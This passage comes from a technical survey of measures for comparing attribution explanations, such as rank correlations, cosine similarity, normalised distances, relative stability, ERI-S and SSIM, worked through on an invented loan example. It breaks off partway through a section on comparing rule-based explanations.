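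The high LENS scores under attack also come from attacks designed against other measures. Kamath and colleagues built an attack against LENS itself, but it was weaker than the original attack by both measures, and they suggest that a strong one may require fundamentally different ideas. Until someone develops a strong attack against LENS, a high LENS score is only weak evidence that an explanation can withstand manipulation.

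The objection to top-k intersection still holds for images, where neighbouring pixels usually show the same thing, but it does not apply to a loan application. Even if age is next to loan amount in the bank's table, replacing one with the other changes the explanation's meaning.

The same work shows that top-k intersection does not always give the lowest score. Under random noise, integrated gradients on the digits had a top-100 intersection of 0.75 but a ρ of only 0.53 and a τ of 0.43. On the flower photographs, top-1,000 intersection was 0.82, ρ was 0.96 and τ was 0.83. One likely reason for the low correlations on the digits is the black pixels around them. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels a weight of exactly zero, and noise then puts them in an arbitrary order. That would reduce the rank correlations but hardly affect the top 100.

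### Reasons for choosing one measure

Most recent studies that explain their choice of measure give more weight to the top of the ranking. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) rejects Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule over the full ranking because they treat top and bottom places alike, while researchers care more about the top. It instead uses the Jaccard index, a version of Kendall's tau for the top features, and average overlap. It also describes an earlier study that kept the full ranking but added a penalty of 1/k for a swap involving place k, so that changes near the top count more.

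*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) combines measures, guided by evidence on how practitioners use explanations. It compares repeated runs of SHAP on one input, so it measures repeatability. The Jaccard index shows whether the top set has changed but ignores order within the set, so the paper also uses rank-biased overlap. For C, with k = 2, the Jaccard index would be 1, and only rank-biased overlap would show that income and debt had swapped places.

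Mikriukov and colleagues chose rank correlations computed on the full list of features for their tabular data on wines, beans, rice grains and proteins, because these measures don't depend on the scale of the weights. They compare individual explanations with Kendall's τ, which they consider more sensitive to local changes of order. For example, swapping three separate pairs of neighbours among six features reduces τ to 0.6 but Spearman's ρ only to 0.829. They use ρ only for trends across noise levels, such as whether explanations become less stable as the model becomes less certain. There it correlates two series of averages and does not compare explanations.

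They call an explanation stable if τ is at least 0.7, which means that at least 85% of the pairs keep their order. They then set aside the half of the inputs on which the model was least certain. Of the remaining explanations, 100% were stable for rice, 99.6% for beans and 73.5% for wine. The threshold behind these percentages is the same regardless of which pairs change. The rice data have seven features, which form 21 pairs, and τ stays above 0.7 when up to three pairs are reversed. The most important feature could therefore fall to fourth place and the explanation would still count as stable. By the same threshold, C is a stable explanation of the loan refusal and B is not.

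## How do cosine similarity and normalised distance compare explanations?

Cosine similarity and distance use the weights themselves, unlike rank correlation and top-k intersection, so they can distinguish a large shift in one feature's weight from a small one. The tester then has to decide whether the overall size of the weights should count.

### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

One can picture an attribution as an arrow with a direction and a length, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

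cos(A, B) = (sum of a × b over all features) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the loan example, A has length 0.527 and B has length 0.520, and the products add up to 0.2633, so the cosine is 0.961. C has a cosine of 0.964. D has a cosine of 1, because multiplying every weight by 3 makes the arrow longer without changing its direction.

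Small weights hardly affect the cosine. Income and debt account for 90% of the squared length of A, so an explanation that kept those two weights and set the other four to zero would still have a cosine of 0.949 with A. B rearranges the four minor features and C swaps the two main ones, yet their cosines with A differ by only 0.003. Their Spearman's rho values are much further apart, at 0.543 for B and 0.943 for C.

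Unlike a ranking by absolute value, cosine similarity depends on the signs of the weights. If the weight of debt in A changed from 0.30 to −0.30, the cosine would fall to 0.352.

Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each explanation's mean weight from all its weights. It is 0.900 for B, 0.910 for C and 1 for D. The subtraction matters most when all the weights are positive, because the arrows then already point in roughly the same direction. If two unrelated explanations have many features and each weight is a random number between 0 and 1, their cosine is about 0.75, while their Pearson correlation averages 0. A cosine of 0.75 between two heat maps without negative weights may therefore be very little evidence that they agree.

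The subtraction can also hide a change in the explanation. Adding 0.1 to every weight in A leaves the Pearson correlation at 1, although a feature that had no effect before would now seem to have one. The cosine falls slightly, to 0.977. Pearson correlation is also erratic when the weights are nearly equal, as Wang and Kong (2022) warn in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*. Suppose three features have a weight of 0.17 and three have 0.16, and a perturbation exchanges the two groups. The Pearson correlation is −1, the worst possible value, although each weight has changed by only 0.01. The cosine is 0.998.

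The formula that Subhash and colleagues print for Pearson correlation is cosine similarity, because it doesn't subtract the means. It gives 0.961 for B instead of 0.900.

### Four ways to normalise a distance

The Euclidean distance between two attributions is the length of their difference:

d(A, B) = √(sum of (a − b)²)

This gives 0.147 for B, 0.141 for C and 1.054 for D. The numbers mean little on their own, because explanation methods produce weights of very different sizes. A method whose weights are typically around 100 will show larger distances than one whose weights are around 0.1, even if both are equally robust. Testers therefore normalise, and the main ways of doing so treat D quite differently:

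| Measure | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.147 | 0.141 | 1.054 |
| Distance divided by the length of A | 0.279 | 0.268 | 2.000 |
| Distance after scaling each explanation to sum to 1 | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0 |
| Distance divided by the range of A's weights | 0.397 | 0.382 | 2.849 |
| 1/(1 + distance), where higher is better | 0.872 | 0.876 | 0.487 |

Dividing by the length of the original explanation expresses the change relative to that length. The result depends on which explanation counts as the original. Going from A to D gives 2.0, but from D to A gives 0.667. The result also becomes very large when the original weights are all close to zero, as they are for a gradient explanation where the model's output is nearly flat.

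Subhash and colleagues describe scaling the weights to sum to one as a first step for all the similarity measures they list for images. This works well for positive weights but can fail badly for signed ones. The weights 0.50 and −0.49, for example, sum to 0.01, so scaling turns them into 50 and −49. If the second weight then moves to −0.48, the scaled weights become 25 and −24, so a change of 0.01 produces a distance of about 35. Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights avoids this and gives a distance of about 0.007.

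A tester can use the range to normalise in two ways. She can divide the distance by the gap between the largest and smallest original weight, which is 0.37 for A, or she can rescale each explanation to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which again makes D identical to A. With the second method, a single extreme pixel can change the whole map. If the brightest pixel's weight doubles and the darkest stays at 0, every other pixel's rescaled weight halves, even though its original weight is unchanged.

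The transform 1/(1 + d) converts a distance into a score between 0 and 1, but the score still depends on the units of the weights. If the method had reported the same weights in units 1,000 times smaller, the distance for B would rise from 0.147 to 147 and its score would fall from 0.872 to 0.007.

Some testers use the mean squared error, which divides the squared distance by the number of features. It is 0.0036 for B. Adding 94 features with zero weight in both explanations would lower it to about 0.0002, so a heat map with a large black border can look very robust by this measure. Scaling both explanations to a length of 1 before taking the Euclidean distance gives no information beyond cosine similarity, because the square of that distance is always 2 × (1 − cosine).

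### When is a change of scale a real change?

If the weights are in units of the model's output, as with SHAP values and integrated gradients, their size is part of the explanation, and scaling them to sum to one would hide a real change.

Whether a difference in length between two gradients matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a bank computes the probability of refusal with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability p. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the model's weights. It has the same direction for every applicant, so the cosine between any two gradients is 1, but it is 2.75 times as long at p = 0.55 as at p = 0.90. An applicant who asks which feature matters most gets the same answer at both probabilities, but one who asks how much an extra 1,000 euros of income would improve her chances gets an answer 2.75 times as large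 at 0.55.

A difference in scale between two methods, however, usually reflects only how each method reports its results. Scale also doesn't matter to someone who only looks at heat maps, if the software brightens each map until its top pixel is white. Dividing by the length of the original explanation seems the best of the four options in most cases for comparing the robustness of several methods. It removes the difference in scale between the methods but still shows when one method's weights triple between two nearly identical inputs.

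### Relative stability

The three scores that Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2022 also aim to make methods comparable. All three have the same numerator, the proportional change in the explanation. With e(x) for the explanation of the original input x and y for a perturbed input with the same predicted label, the first is

relative input stability = max ‖(e(x) − e(y)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − y) / x‖

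The other two measures replace the denominator. Relative representation stability uses ‖(L(x) − L(y)) / L(x)‖, where L(x) is the list of numbers that a hidden layer computes for x. Relative output stability uses ‖h(x) − h(y)‖, where h gives the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. A small minimum value keeps each denominator from reaching zero. Higher scores mean less robust explanations.

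Dividing by the proportional change in the input removes the dependence on units that affects the local Lipschitz ratio. Dividing by the change in the hidden layer corrects for cases where the model reaches the same label through different internal computations. Dividing by the change in the logits serves a similar purpose when the tester can see the model's outputs but not its inner layers.

Suppose the explanation changes from A to C, which makes the numerator 0.42. If the input changed by 0.02, the hidden layer by 0.42 and the logits by 0.1, dividing by these changes gives scores of 21, 1 and 4.2. The explanation looks very sensitive by the first score, but by the second it looks to have changed about as much as the hidden layer did. An engineer may find the second score more informative, but the applicant, who has to act on the explanation, may not care whether the model or the explanation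 method was responsible for the change.

The numerator has a serious weakness, because it divides each feature's change by that feature's weight in A, so a feature with a small weight can dominate the total. The number of earlier loans has the smallest weight in A, 0.03. Its weight rises to 0.11 in B, a proportional change of 2.67, and this feature alone contributes 72% of the squared total.

| Feature | Proportional change in B | Proportional change in C |
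|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Existing debt | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Loan amount | 0.58 | 0 |
| Time in current job | 0.70 | 0 |
| Age | 1.40 | 0 |
| Number of earlier loans | 2.67 | 0 |
| Numerator | 3.15 | 0.42 |

B therefore seems more than seven times as unstable as C, although the plain Euclidean distances differ by 4%. Minor features barely affect cosine similarity but can dominate relative stability. A weight of exactly zero makes the numerator infinite or undefined if the weight then changes, and the minimum value in the denominator does not prevent this. The numerator also grows with the number of features. For example, tripling all the weights gives 4.9 for six features and 20 for a hundred.

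Small values in the input have the opposite effect, because a little noise changes a feature of x that is close to zero by a huge percentage. This inflates the denominator and makes the explanation look robust. Many datasets contain features that are 0 for most people, such as the number of earlier defaults.

Dividing the length of the change by the length of the original, ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ / ‖e(x)‖, would avoid most of these problems and still make methods comparable. Agarwal and colleagues seem to have something like this in mind in their proof of an upper limit for relative input stability, which they derive from relative representation stability. They treat the proportional change of a vector as its change in length divided by its length. That step is valid when dividing by the length of the whole vector but not when dividing feature by feature, so the limit can fail when a hidden unit is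 close to zero.

The limit always held in their experiments. They call it tight, although it was on average 233% above the measured value, or more than three times as large. Besides German Credit, they used 18,876 records from COMPAS and 48,842 from Adult, a dataset about people's incomes. The models were logistic regression and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. One of the seven explanation methods was a control that assigned random weights.

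SmoothGrad led the other methods by 12.7% on average. The design of the test may have helped it, because the researchers used 0.05 for both the noise in its copies and the perturbations in the test. Its explanations of an input and a perturbed version therefore drew on heavily overlapping regions.

Relative input stability had a lower median score than the other two versions for every method. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of input differences on the score. The three denominators are on different scales, so the lower median does not show that explanations are more robust to changes in the input than to changes in the model.

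### A cosine that also counts magnitude

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, try to combine direction and size in one score. They offer plain cosine similarity as one option and a modified version as another:

similarity(A, B) = cos(A, B) × (1 − |‖A‖ − ‖B‖| / max(‖A‖, ‖B‖))

The second factor is 1 if the two arrows are equally long and shrinks as their lengths diverge. If it were applied directly to A and D, it would be 1/3, a sensible penalty for tripling every weight.

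However, REVEL divides each explanation by its largest absolute weight before applying the formula. This turns D back into A, so D scores 1. The magnitude term no longer reflects a change of scale, but it still reflects a change in how evenly the weights are spread. An explanation with all its weight on one of six features then has a length of 1, and one with six equal weights has a length of 2.45. B scores 0.925 and C stays at 0.964. Testers who want the formula to register a change of scale have to leave out the division.

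Sevillano-García and colleagues designed the score to measure repeatability by averaging the similarity over pairs of runs on the same input. They divided pictures from four collections into square patches and computed five explanations of each picture. LIME became less repeatable as the number of patches increased and more repeatable as it queried the model more often. With 64 patches and 800 queries, SHAP was more repeatable than LIME. They suggest that SHAP draws its altered copies of a picture from such a narrow neighbourhood that every run uses almost the same ones, so its greater repeatability doesn't mean its explanations are better.

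They prefer the cosine to counting shared top features partly because it penalises a change in a feature's sign. They also correctly write that both versions penalise explanations with different top features, but the penalty can be tiny. C has a different top feature from A and still scores 0.964.

### Reliability scores from 2026

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, introduced a family of scores called the Explanation Reliability Index. The member that measures explanation robustness is ERI-S. The tester adds random noise to the input many times and computes the mean distance between the new explanations and the original, called the drift:

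ERI-S(x) = 1 / (1 + drift)

A score of 1 means the explanation never changed. Other metrics in the family apply the same transform after different changes, such as duplicating a feature or training the model for longer.

The definition does not specify a distance. Sengupta and colleagues mention the sum of absolute differences, Euclidean distance and cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. If D were the only perturbed explanation, ERI-S would be 0.487 with Euclidean distance and a perfect 1 with cosine distance. When they recomputed their scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distance, the explanation methods kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. This supports using ERI-S to rank methods, but a single value is hard to interpret without knowing the distance and noise level used.

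High ERI-S values for images need particular care. Integrated gradients scored 0.9921 on a network trained on CIFAR-10, but a CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so each weight may be very small. Suppose one heat map spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over half of these numbers, and another spreads it over the other half. The two maps do not overlap at all, but their Euclidean distance is only 0.036, which gives an ERI-S of 0.965. Sengupta and colleagues exclude CIFAR-10 from their main comparison because drift in images is not directly comparable to drift in other data.

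That comparison covers brain recordings, movement data from smartphones and Norwegian electricity demand. Integrated gradients had a drift between 0.9966 and 0.9977 on all three, or an ERI-S of about 0.50. Random weights had drifts of 7.07, 32.56 and 6.36, or ERI-S values of 0.12, 0.03 and 0.14. MCIR, a method by some of the same researchers, had the lowest drift, exactly 0, but they note that this is true by construction.

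The table lists the drift of SHAP between training checkpoints on the movement data as −0.2885, but a mean of distances cannot be negative, so some entries may be similarities. If the 0.9968 for integrated gradients were a similarity, it would mean near-perfect robustness instead of a mediocre score. Until it is clear which entries are distances and which are similarities, the table is weak evidence about any particular method.

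Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use the same transform to check whether explanations are equally robust for different groups of people, such as Black women and white men. They first divide each attribution by the sum of its absolute weights, which removes differences in scale. They then apply 1/(1 + d) to the distance for each perturbed copy and average the scores, whereas ERI-S averages the distances first. With two copies at distances 0 and 1, their method gives 0.75 and ERI-S gives 0.67, so a few large changes lower the score less in their version.

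The lowest possible score is 1/3, although they write that highly inconsistent explanations approach a score of zero. Their normalisation makes the absolute weights of each attribution add up to 1, so no attribution can be longer than 1 and two of them can be at most 2 apart. Without negative weights, the lowest possible score is 0.41. A score of 0.5 is therefore close to the minimum.

### Does a high cosine mean a similar ranking?

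Wang and Kong wanted to train networks whose explanations rank features in the same order under attack. Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of features, is unsuitable as a training target because it stays constant until two features change places and then jumps, while training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. They argue that cosine similarity is a good substitute, and a better one than a distance. In one example, three perturbed heat maps were equally far from the original by the sum of absolute differences, but their values of tau differed greatly, and cosine similarity changed with tau.

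They support this with a theorem about an original attribution and two perturbed ones, X and X′. It has several conditions:

- The original has only positive weights, drawn at random, and X and X′ have no negative weights.
- One can turn X into X′ through a series of steps, each of which either swaps two weights or shrinks one.
- No step raises the cosine with the original.

Under these conditions, the expected tau with the original is at least as high for X as for X′. The expectation is over all random originals that meet the cosine condition.

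The theorem is about averages, so individual explanations may not follow it. The attribution (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.006, 0.004) ranks the loan features exactly as A does, so its tau with A is 1, but its cosine is only 0.795. B has a much higher cosine, 0.961, but a tau of 0.467. A small difference in cosine also doesn't imply a small difference in ranking, since C has almost the same cosine as B but a tau of 0.867. The theorem's condition on signs excludes many real attributions, because integrated gradients and SHAP both produce negative weights.

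Wang and Kong's experiments test the substitution more directly. They added a penalty of 1 − cosine to three existing methods of adversarial training and attacked the resulting networks on three image datasets. Tau rose in eight of the nine combinations of method and dataset, by between 0.004 and 0.40. The largest gain, from 0.258 to 0.657, was on pictures of clothing. In the ninth combination, on handwritten digits, tau fell from 0.185 to 0.158, although they write that their penalty improved on the existing methods.

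Pearson correlation did worse than cosine similarity as a training target. With the training method that benefited most from the cosine penalty, a Pearson penalty gave a lower tau on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it reduced tau from 0.690 to 0.524, while the cosine penalty left it at 0.694. So raising the cosine during training usually improves the ranking too, but testers who care about the ranking should still measure it directly.

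### The cosine between an explanation and its image

Some papers also use cosine similarity to compare an explanation with its input. Subhash and colleagues report that *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) computes the cosine between a heat map and the photograph it explains, cos(e(x), x). This measures alignment, or how much the heat map looks like the picture, whereas a robustness test would compare two explanations, cos(e(x), e(y)). The two are easy to confuse because Subhash and colleagues list the alignment measure among those for comparing explanations.

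A method that returned the photograph as its explanation would have a perfect alignment of 1, whatever the model did. A constant heat map would have perfect robustness but, for most photographs, a lower alignment. For a loan application, the cosine between the weights and the applicant's data has no useful meaning because it depends on the units the bank used to record the data.

Singh and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much an attacker can change an explanation, and the limit depends on the correlation between the heat map and the image. They therefore train networks to produce heat maps that align better with the image, and report that this improved explanation robustness by about 6 to 18% over earlier methods on three datasets.

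Wang and Kong later tested the same training method under their own attack, with mixed results. On CIFAR-10, the method raised tau from 0.166 for an ordinary network to 0.688. Tau rose only from 0.096 to 0.144 on handwritten digits and from 0.188 to 0.208 on pictures of clothing, and top-k intersection fell on both. Better alignment can make explanations more robust, but a high alignment score cannot replace perturbing the input and comparing the explanations before and after.

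## How does SSIM compare heat maps?

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two pictures one small patch at a time, so the result depends on which pixels are next to each other. Cosine similarity and distance treat a heat map as a list of numbers, so shuffling the pixels of two maps in the same way leaves the result unchanged, even though it changes the shapes a person sees. Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli introduced SSIM in 2004 to judge image quality, for example how much compression has degraded a photograph. Squared error is a poor measure of this because brightening every pixel a little can produce as large an error as heavy noise, while barely changing how the picture looks. Researchers later applied SSIM to heat maps, using the weights in place of brightness.

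### Brightness, contrast and structure

For two patches A and B, let μ be the mean weight, σ² the variance and σAB the covariance, which is positive if the two maps tend to be high in the same places. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) writes out three terms for a pair of heat maps:

brightness = (2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1)

contrast = (2σAσB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

structure = (σAB + C3) / (σAσB + C3)

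The brightness term is 1 if the means are equal, and the contrast term is 1 if the weights are equally spread out. Apart from its constant, the structure term is the Pearson correlation. SSIM is the product of the three. In the standard form, which *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) describes, C3 is half of C2, and contrast and structure merge into one factor:

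SSIM(A, B) = (2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

The two remaining constants, C1 and C2, keep the denominators from reaching zero. They also make SSIM less sensitive to differences in very dark or flat areas, which the eye hardly notices. They are defined as C1 = (K1L)² and C2 = (K2L)², where L is the range of values a pixel can take. Common choices are K1 = 0.01 and K2 = 0.03, so when L = 1, C1 is 0.0001 and C2 is 0.0009.

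A loan application is not a picture, but the formula works for any two lists of numbers. With both constants set to zero, the three altered attributions compare with A as follows:

| Term | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Contrast | 0.999 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Structure | 0.900 | 0.910 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.36 |

B and C have the same mean as A and almost the same spread, so their SSIM with A is almost equal to their Pearson correlation with A. D has the same structure as A but three times the mean and spread. Each difference multiplies its SSIM with A by 0.6, although its cosine similarity with A is 1.

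### What the sliding window adds

To compare real heat maps, software computes SSIM inside a small square window, moves the window across both maps one pixel at a time, and averages the results. The default window in scikit-image, a widely used image-processing library, is 7 by 7 pixels.

The window makes the score depend on fine detail. Suppose two 224 by 224 pixel heat maps both have average weights of about 0.8 in the left half and 0.2 in the right half. Each pixel lies 0.1 above or below the average for its half, at random and independently in the two maps. SSIM over the whole map is 0.90 because both maps have higher weights on the left. With a 7 by 7 window it falls to about 0.07, since most windows lie inside one half and contain only the unrelated variation. A 51 by 51 window gives about 0.27. The whole-map score would be more useful for checking which side of the picture mattered,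 but a doctor looking for the edge of a tumour needs the detail.

Blank areas, by contrast, raise SSIM. Where both maps are zero, only the constants remain in the formula, and they cancel to give a perfect 1. Suppose a heat map is blank except for a vertical line one pixel wide, with a weight of 1. If the line moves one pixel to the right, top-k intersection falls to 0, but SSIM with a 7 by 7 window is 0.96. If the line moves to the far side of the picture, SSIM is still 0.94, so the high score has little to do with how small the shift was. Nearly all of the score comes from windows that contain no line. For the one-pixel shift, the windows that contain both the old line and the new one give −0.16.

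SSIM can also be misleading for photographs, which Wang and his co-authors designed it to compare. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows that it is often close to 1 along edges even where the error is large. Since many heat maps consist largely of edges, SSIM may overstate how well they agree. In *The Generalizability of Explanations*, Tan (2023) computes SSIM for heat maps but treats it only as a reference, citing evidence that it is a problematic measure of how similar two pictures look.

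### Preprocessing can decide the score

Scaling both maps to sum to one, the first step that Subhash and colleagues describe, can make SSIM meaningless. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 weights, so the average weight after scaling is about 0.00002. Suppose one map spreads its weight evenly over the white squares of a one-pixel chessboard and the other over the black squares. The maps are exact opposites, and with the constants at zero their SSIM is about −1. But if the software sets L, the range of the weights, to 1, then C2 is more than two million times the variance of either map, and the score is 0.999998. Almost any two diffuse maps scaled this way would also score near 1. Setting L to the actual range of the weights brings the score for the chessboards back to about −1.

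Testers can instead rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which matches the usual constants. This hides changes of scale, so D would score 1 instead of 0.36. A single extreme pixel can bring back the problem with the constants. If one pixel in each map is 100 times as strong as any other, rescaling leaves the rest of the map between 0 and 0.01, and the opposite chessboards score about 0.89.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to dividing by the largest weight because the maximum varies widely from map to map. They instead divide by the square root of the average squared weight. This gives all maps the same overall strength and leaves zeros unchanged, so a zero still means that a pixel made no contribution.

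Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. If the weight of debt in A changes from 0.30 to −0.30, SSIM with its constants set to zero is 0.12 for the signed weights and 1 for their absolute values.

Keeping the signs can also give misleading scores, because Wang and his co-authors designed the formula for brightness, which is never negative. If every weight in A changes sign, so that each reason for the refusal becomes a reason against it, the brightness factor and the second factor are both −1. Their product is 1, so SSIM rates the reversed explanation as identical to the original, while cosine similarity gives −1. On a heat map, this happens in windows where the average weight is well away from zero. In windows where positive and negative weights nearly cancel, C1 keeps the brightness factor near 1, and the same reversal scores close to −1. Testers can avoid the problem by rescaling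 a map from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, so that 0.5 represents zero. A and its reversal then score −0.95.

SSIM can therefore be negative even for maps without negative weights, if one map is high where the other is low. But Mikriukov and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Software that cut off negative values to fit this range would give opposite maps the same score as unrelated ones.

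### A test in which the heat map should change

Other authors followed *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) in using SSIM to compare heat maps. That study kept the photograph the same and randomised the network, so it tested a different kind of sensitivity from the one in robustness tests, and low scores were the desired result. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, with random numbers. They did this in 17 steps, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the new heat map with the original after each step. If a method still gives the same map once all the learned weights are gone, the map can't help an engineer find a fault in the network.

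They scaled the maps to run from −1 to 1, kept the signs and used a 5 by 5 window. To see how unrelated maps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise and got an average SSIM of 0.0003.

The plain gradient changed as it should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, showed no change however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues judged that GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, also passed, yet its SSIM stayed about as high as Guided Backpropagation's. GradCAM sets all negative values to zero, and the resulting blank areas may be part of the reason. The calibration noise covered the whole picture, so 0.0003 is probably far too low a baseline for maps with large blank areas.

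For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, and both SSIM and Spearman's rho on absolute values reflected this similarity, but Spearman's rho on signed values fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same drop after randomising only the last layer. Sundararajan and Taly had already argued in *A Note about* that integrated gradients passes if the tester keeps the signs.

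Researchers still use the test, though not always with SSIM. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of image network and compares the maps with rank and Pearson correlation.

### Manipulated photographs and changed settings

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs imperceptibly so that the heat map resembled a target they had chosen, while all the network's class scores stayed nearly the same. They measured the results with SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. A high SSIM between the manipulated map and the target means the attack succeeded, whereas a high SSIM between the maps before and after a perturbation is a sign of explanation robustness.

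Their follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, uses the same three measures and traces the weakness to the network's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes from one input to the next. It proves that a gradient explanation can change between two inputs by at most the largest curvature times the length of the path between them. A network with less curvature should therefore have more robust explanations.

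The researchers reduced the curvature in three ways: they kept the network's weights small, replaced ReLU with a smooth version called Softplus, and penalised curvature directly during training. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The heat maps with and without the noise were more alike for the modified networks than for an ordinary one, and most alike for the network that combined all three changes.

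Bansal and colleagues borrowed SSIM from the randomisation study for their tests of method settings, which covered two ordinary networks and two adversarially trained ones. Sliding Patch covers one square of the photograph at a time and records the effect on the prediction, while Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blur that destroys the prediction. The average SSIM scores were:

| Method and changed setting | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | ResNet | ResNet, adversarially trained |
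|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of samples | 0.642 | 0.965 | 0.785 | 0.978 |
| Sliding Patch, size changed by one pixel | 0.922 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Sliding Patch, large changes in size | 0.621 | 0.654 | 0.824 | 0.687 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.586 | 0.713 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.741 | 0.957 | 0.722 | 0.948 |

Adversarial training raised the score in nine of the ten comparisons, all except ResNet with large changes in patch size. Blank maps may have affected that row. A patch much smaller than the object hardly changes the prediction, which leaves the heat map empty, and two empty maps score 1. The advantage for LIME is also less certain than it looks in the table, since it did not appear consistently under the study's other two measures. One of these compares the direction of edges and gave LIME high scores throughout. LIME divides a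 photograph into the same regions on every run, so the edges between regions stay in place even when the regions' weights change.

In the test with noisy photographs, the adversarially trained networks scored higher than the ordinary networks on all three measures, but by different amounts. With Spearman's rho, the average similarity of their gradient maps was about 36 times that of the ordinary networks, which is possible only because the ordinary networks scored close to zero.

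SSIM is still used in robustness tests in 2026. Mikriukov and colleagues compared explanations using rank correlation for tables of data on wines and beans, but used SSIM for photographs of healthy and diseased tomato leaves because images are spatial. They perturbed the photographs and compared the heat maps from before and after. They report that explanations are less robust where the model is less certain, as they had found with the tables.

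### Does a low score reward noise?

Binder and colleagues noticed that the randomisation test and tests of faithfulness rank explanation methods very differently. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each method rated most important and measured how far the network's score for the image fell. Guided Backpropagation, which does badly on the randomisation test, did much better in the blurring test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

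They blame this partly on SSIM. Their theorem concerns a patch of two heat maps, one from the original network and one from the randomised network. They hold the mean weights fixed and assume that the expected covariance is not negative, so the maps do not tend to be opposites. The expected size of SSIM is then smallest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2)

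If both patches have a variance of 0.01 and C2 is 0.0009, the limit is 0.043. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would produce maps with zero covariance and so achieve a nearly ideal score, although the maps would be worthless. Real gradients in deep networks behave somewhat like noise, which gives them an advantage in the test. Without the assumption about covariance, noise no longer gives the exact minimum, since SSIM reaches 0 at a covariance of −C2/2. But noise still scores very close to 0, so the objection still applies. Similar results can be proved for Spearman's rho and for a normalised squared error, so switching to either measure does not solve the problem.

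Their other argument is that a method should not get credit for changing its heat map more than the network changed. ResNet has skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet, much of the output was preserved, so much of a faithful heat map should be preserved too. They accept that an explanation should change when the model's parameters change, but they recommend using the score only to check whether it changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

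The theorem holds for any two heat maps that meet its conditions, including those in a robustness test. In that test a higher SSIM is better, so noisy maps worsen a method's result instead of improving it. If the noise comes from a gradient that changes erratically between neighbouring inputs, the low score is correct, because the test is meant to detect such changes. If the noise comes from random sampling, as in LIME, the score mixes explanation robustness with repeatability.

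In a robustness test, mostly blank maps have an unfair advantage, and so do methods that ignore the model, such as the constant maps and the Sobel filter that Stassin and colleagues tested. Guided Backpropagation might do well for a similar reason, since Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps resemble an edge detector's output. The randomisation test can detect such methods, even if the test is too crude to rank the others.

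## How does rule match compare rule-based explanations?

Rank correlation, cosine similarity and SSIM need two lists of numbers of equal length, with the same feature or pixel in each place. Rule sets don't have this form. One explanation of a bank's model may contain three rules and another five, and subtracting "age is 21 or younger" from "income is below 1,480 euros" is meaningless.

A tester could turn each rule set into a list of 1s and 0s, with a place for every possible rule and a 1 wherever the set contains that rule. Any two different rules would then be equally far apart, so "age is 21 or younger" would be as far from "age is 22 or younger" as from a rule about debt. Giving each feature a place, instead of each rule, avoids this problem but discards the thresholds.

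### Shared rules and shared features

Lakkaraju and colleagues use both ideas in their simplest form. For two rule sets, they count

rule match = number of rules present in both sets

feature match = number of features present in both sets

Higher values mean closer agreement. The definition does not specify how closely two rules must agree to match, but the natural reading is that their conditions, thresholds and labels must all be identical.

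An invented example shows how strict that is. An explanation of a bank's model has three rules for denying a loan, and the bank approves everyone who meets none of them. When a tester adds a little noise to the data and rebuilds the explanation, every threshold moves by one unit. The last two columns show how many of 1,000 past applicants meet both versions of each rule and how many meet at least one version.

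| Original rule | Rebuilt rule | Meet both | Meet at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income below 1,480 euros | Below 1,481 euros | 150 | 150 |
| Existing debt above 20,300 euros | Above 20,301 euros | 99 | 100 |
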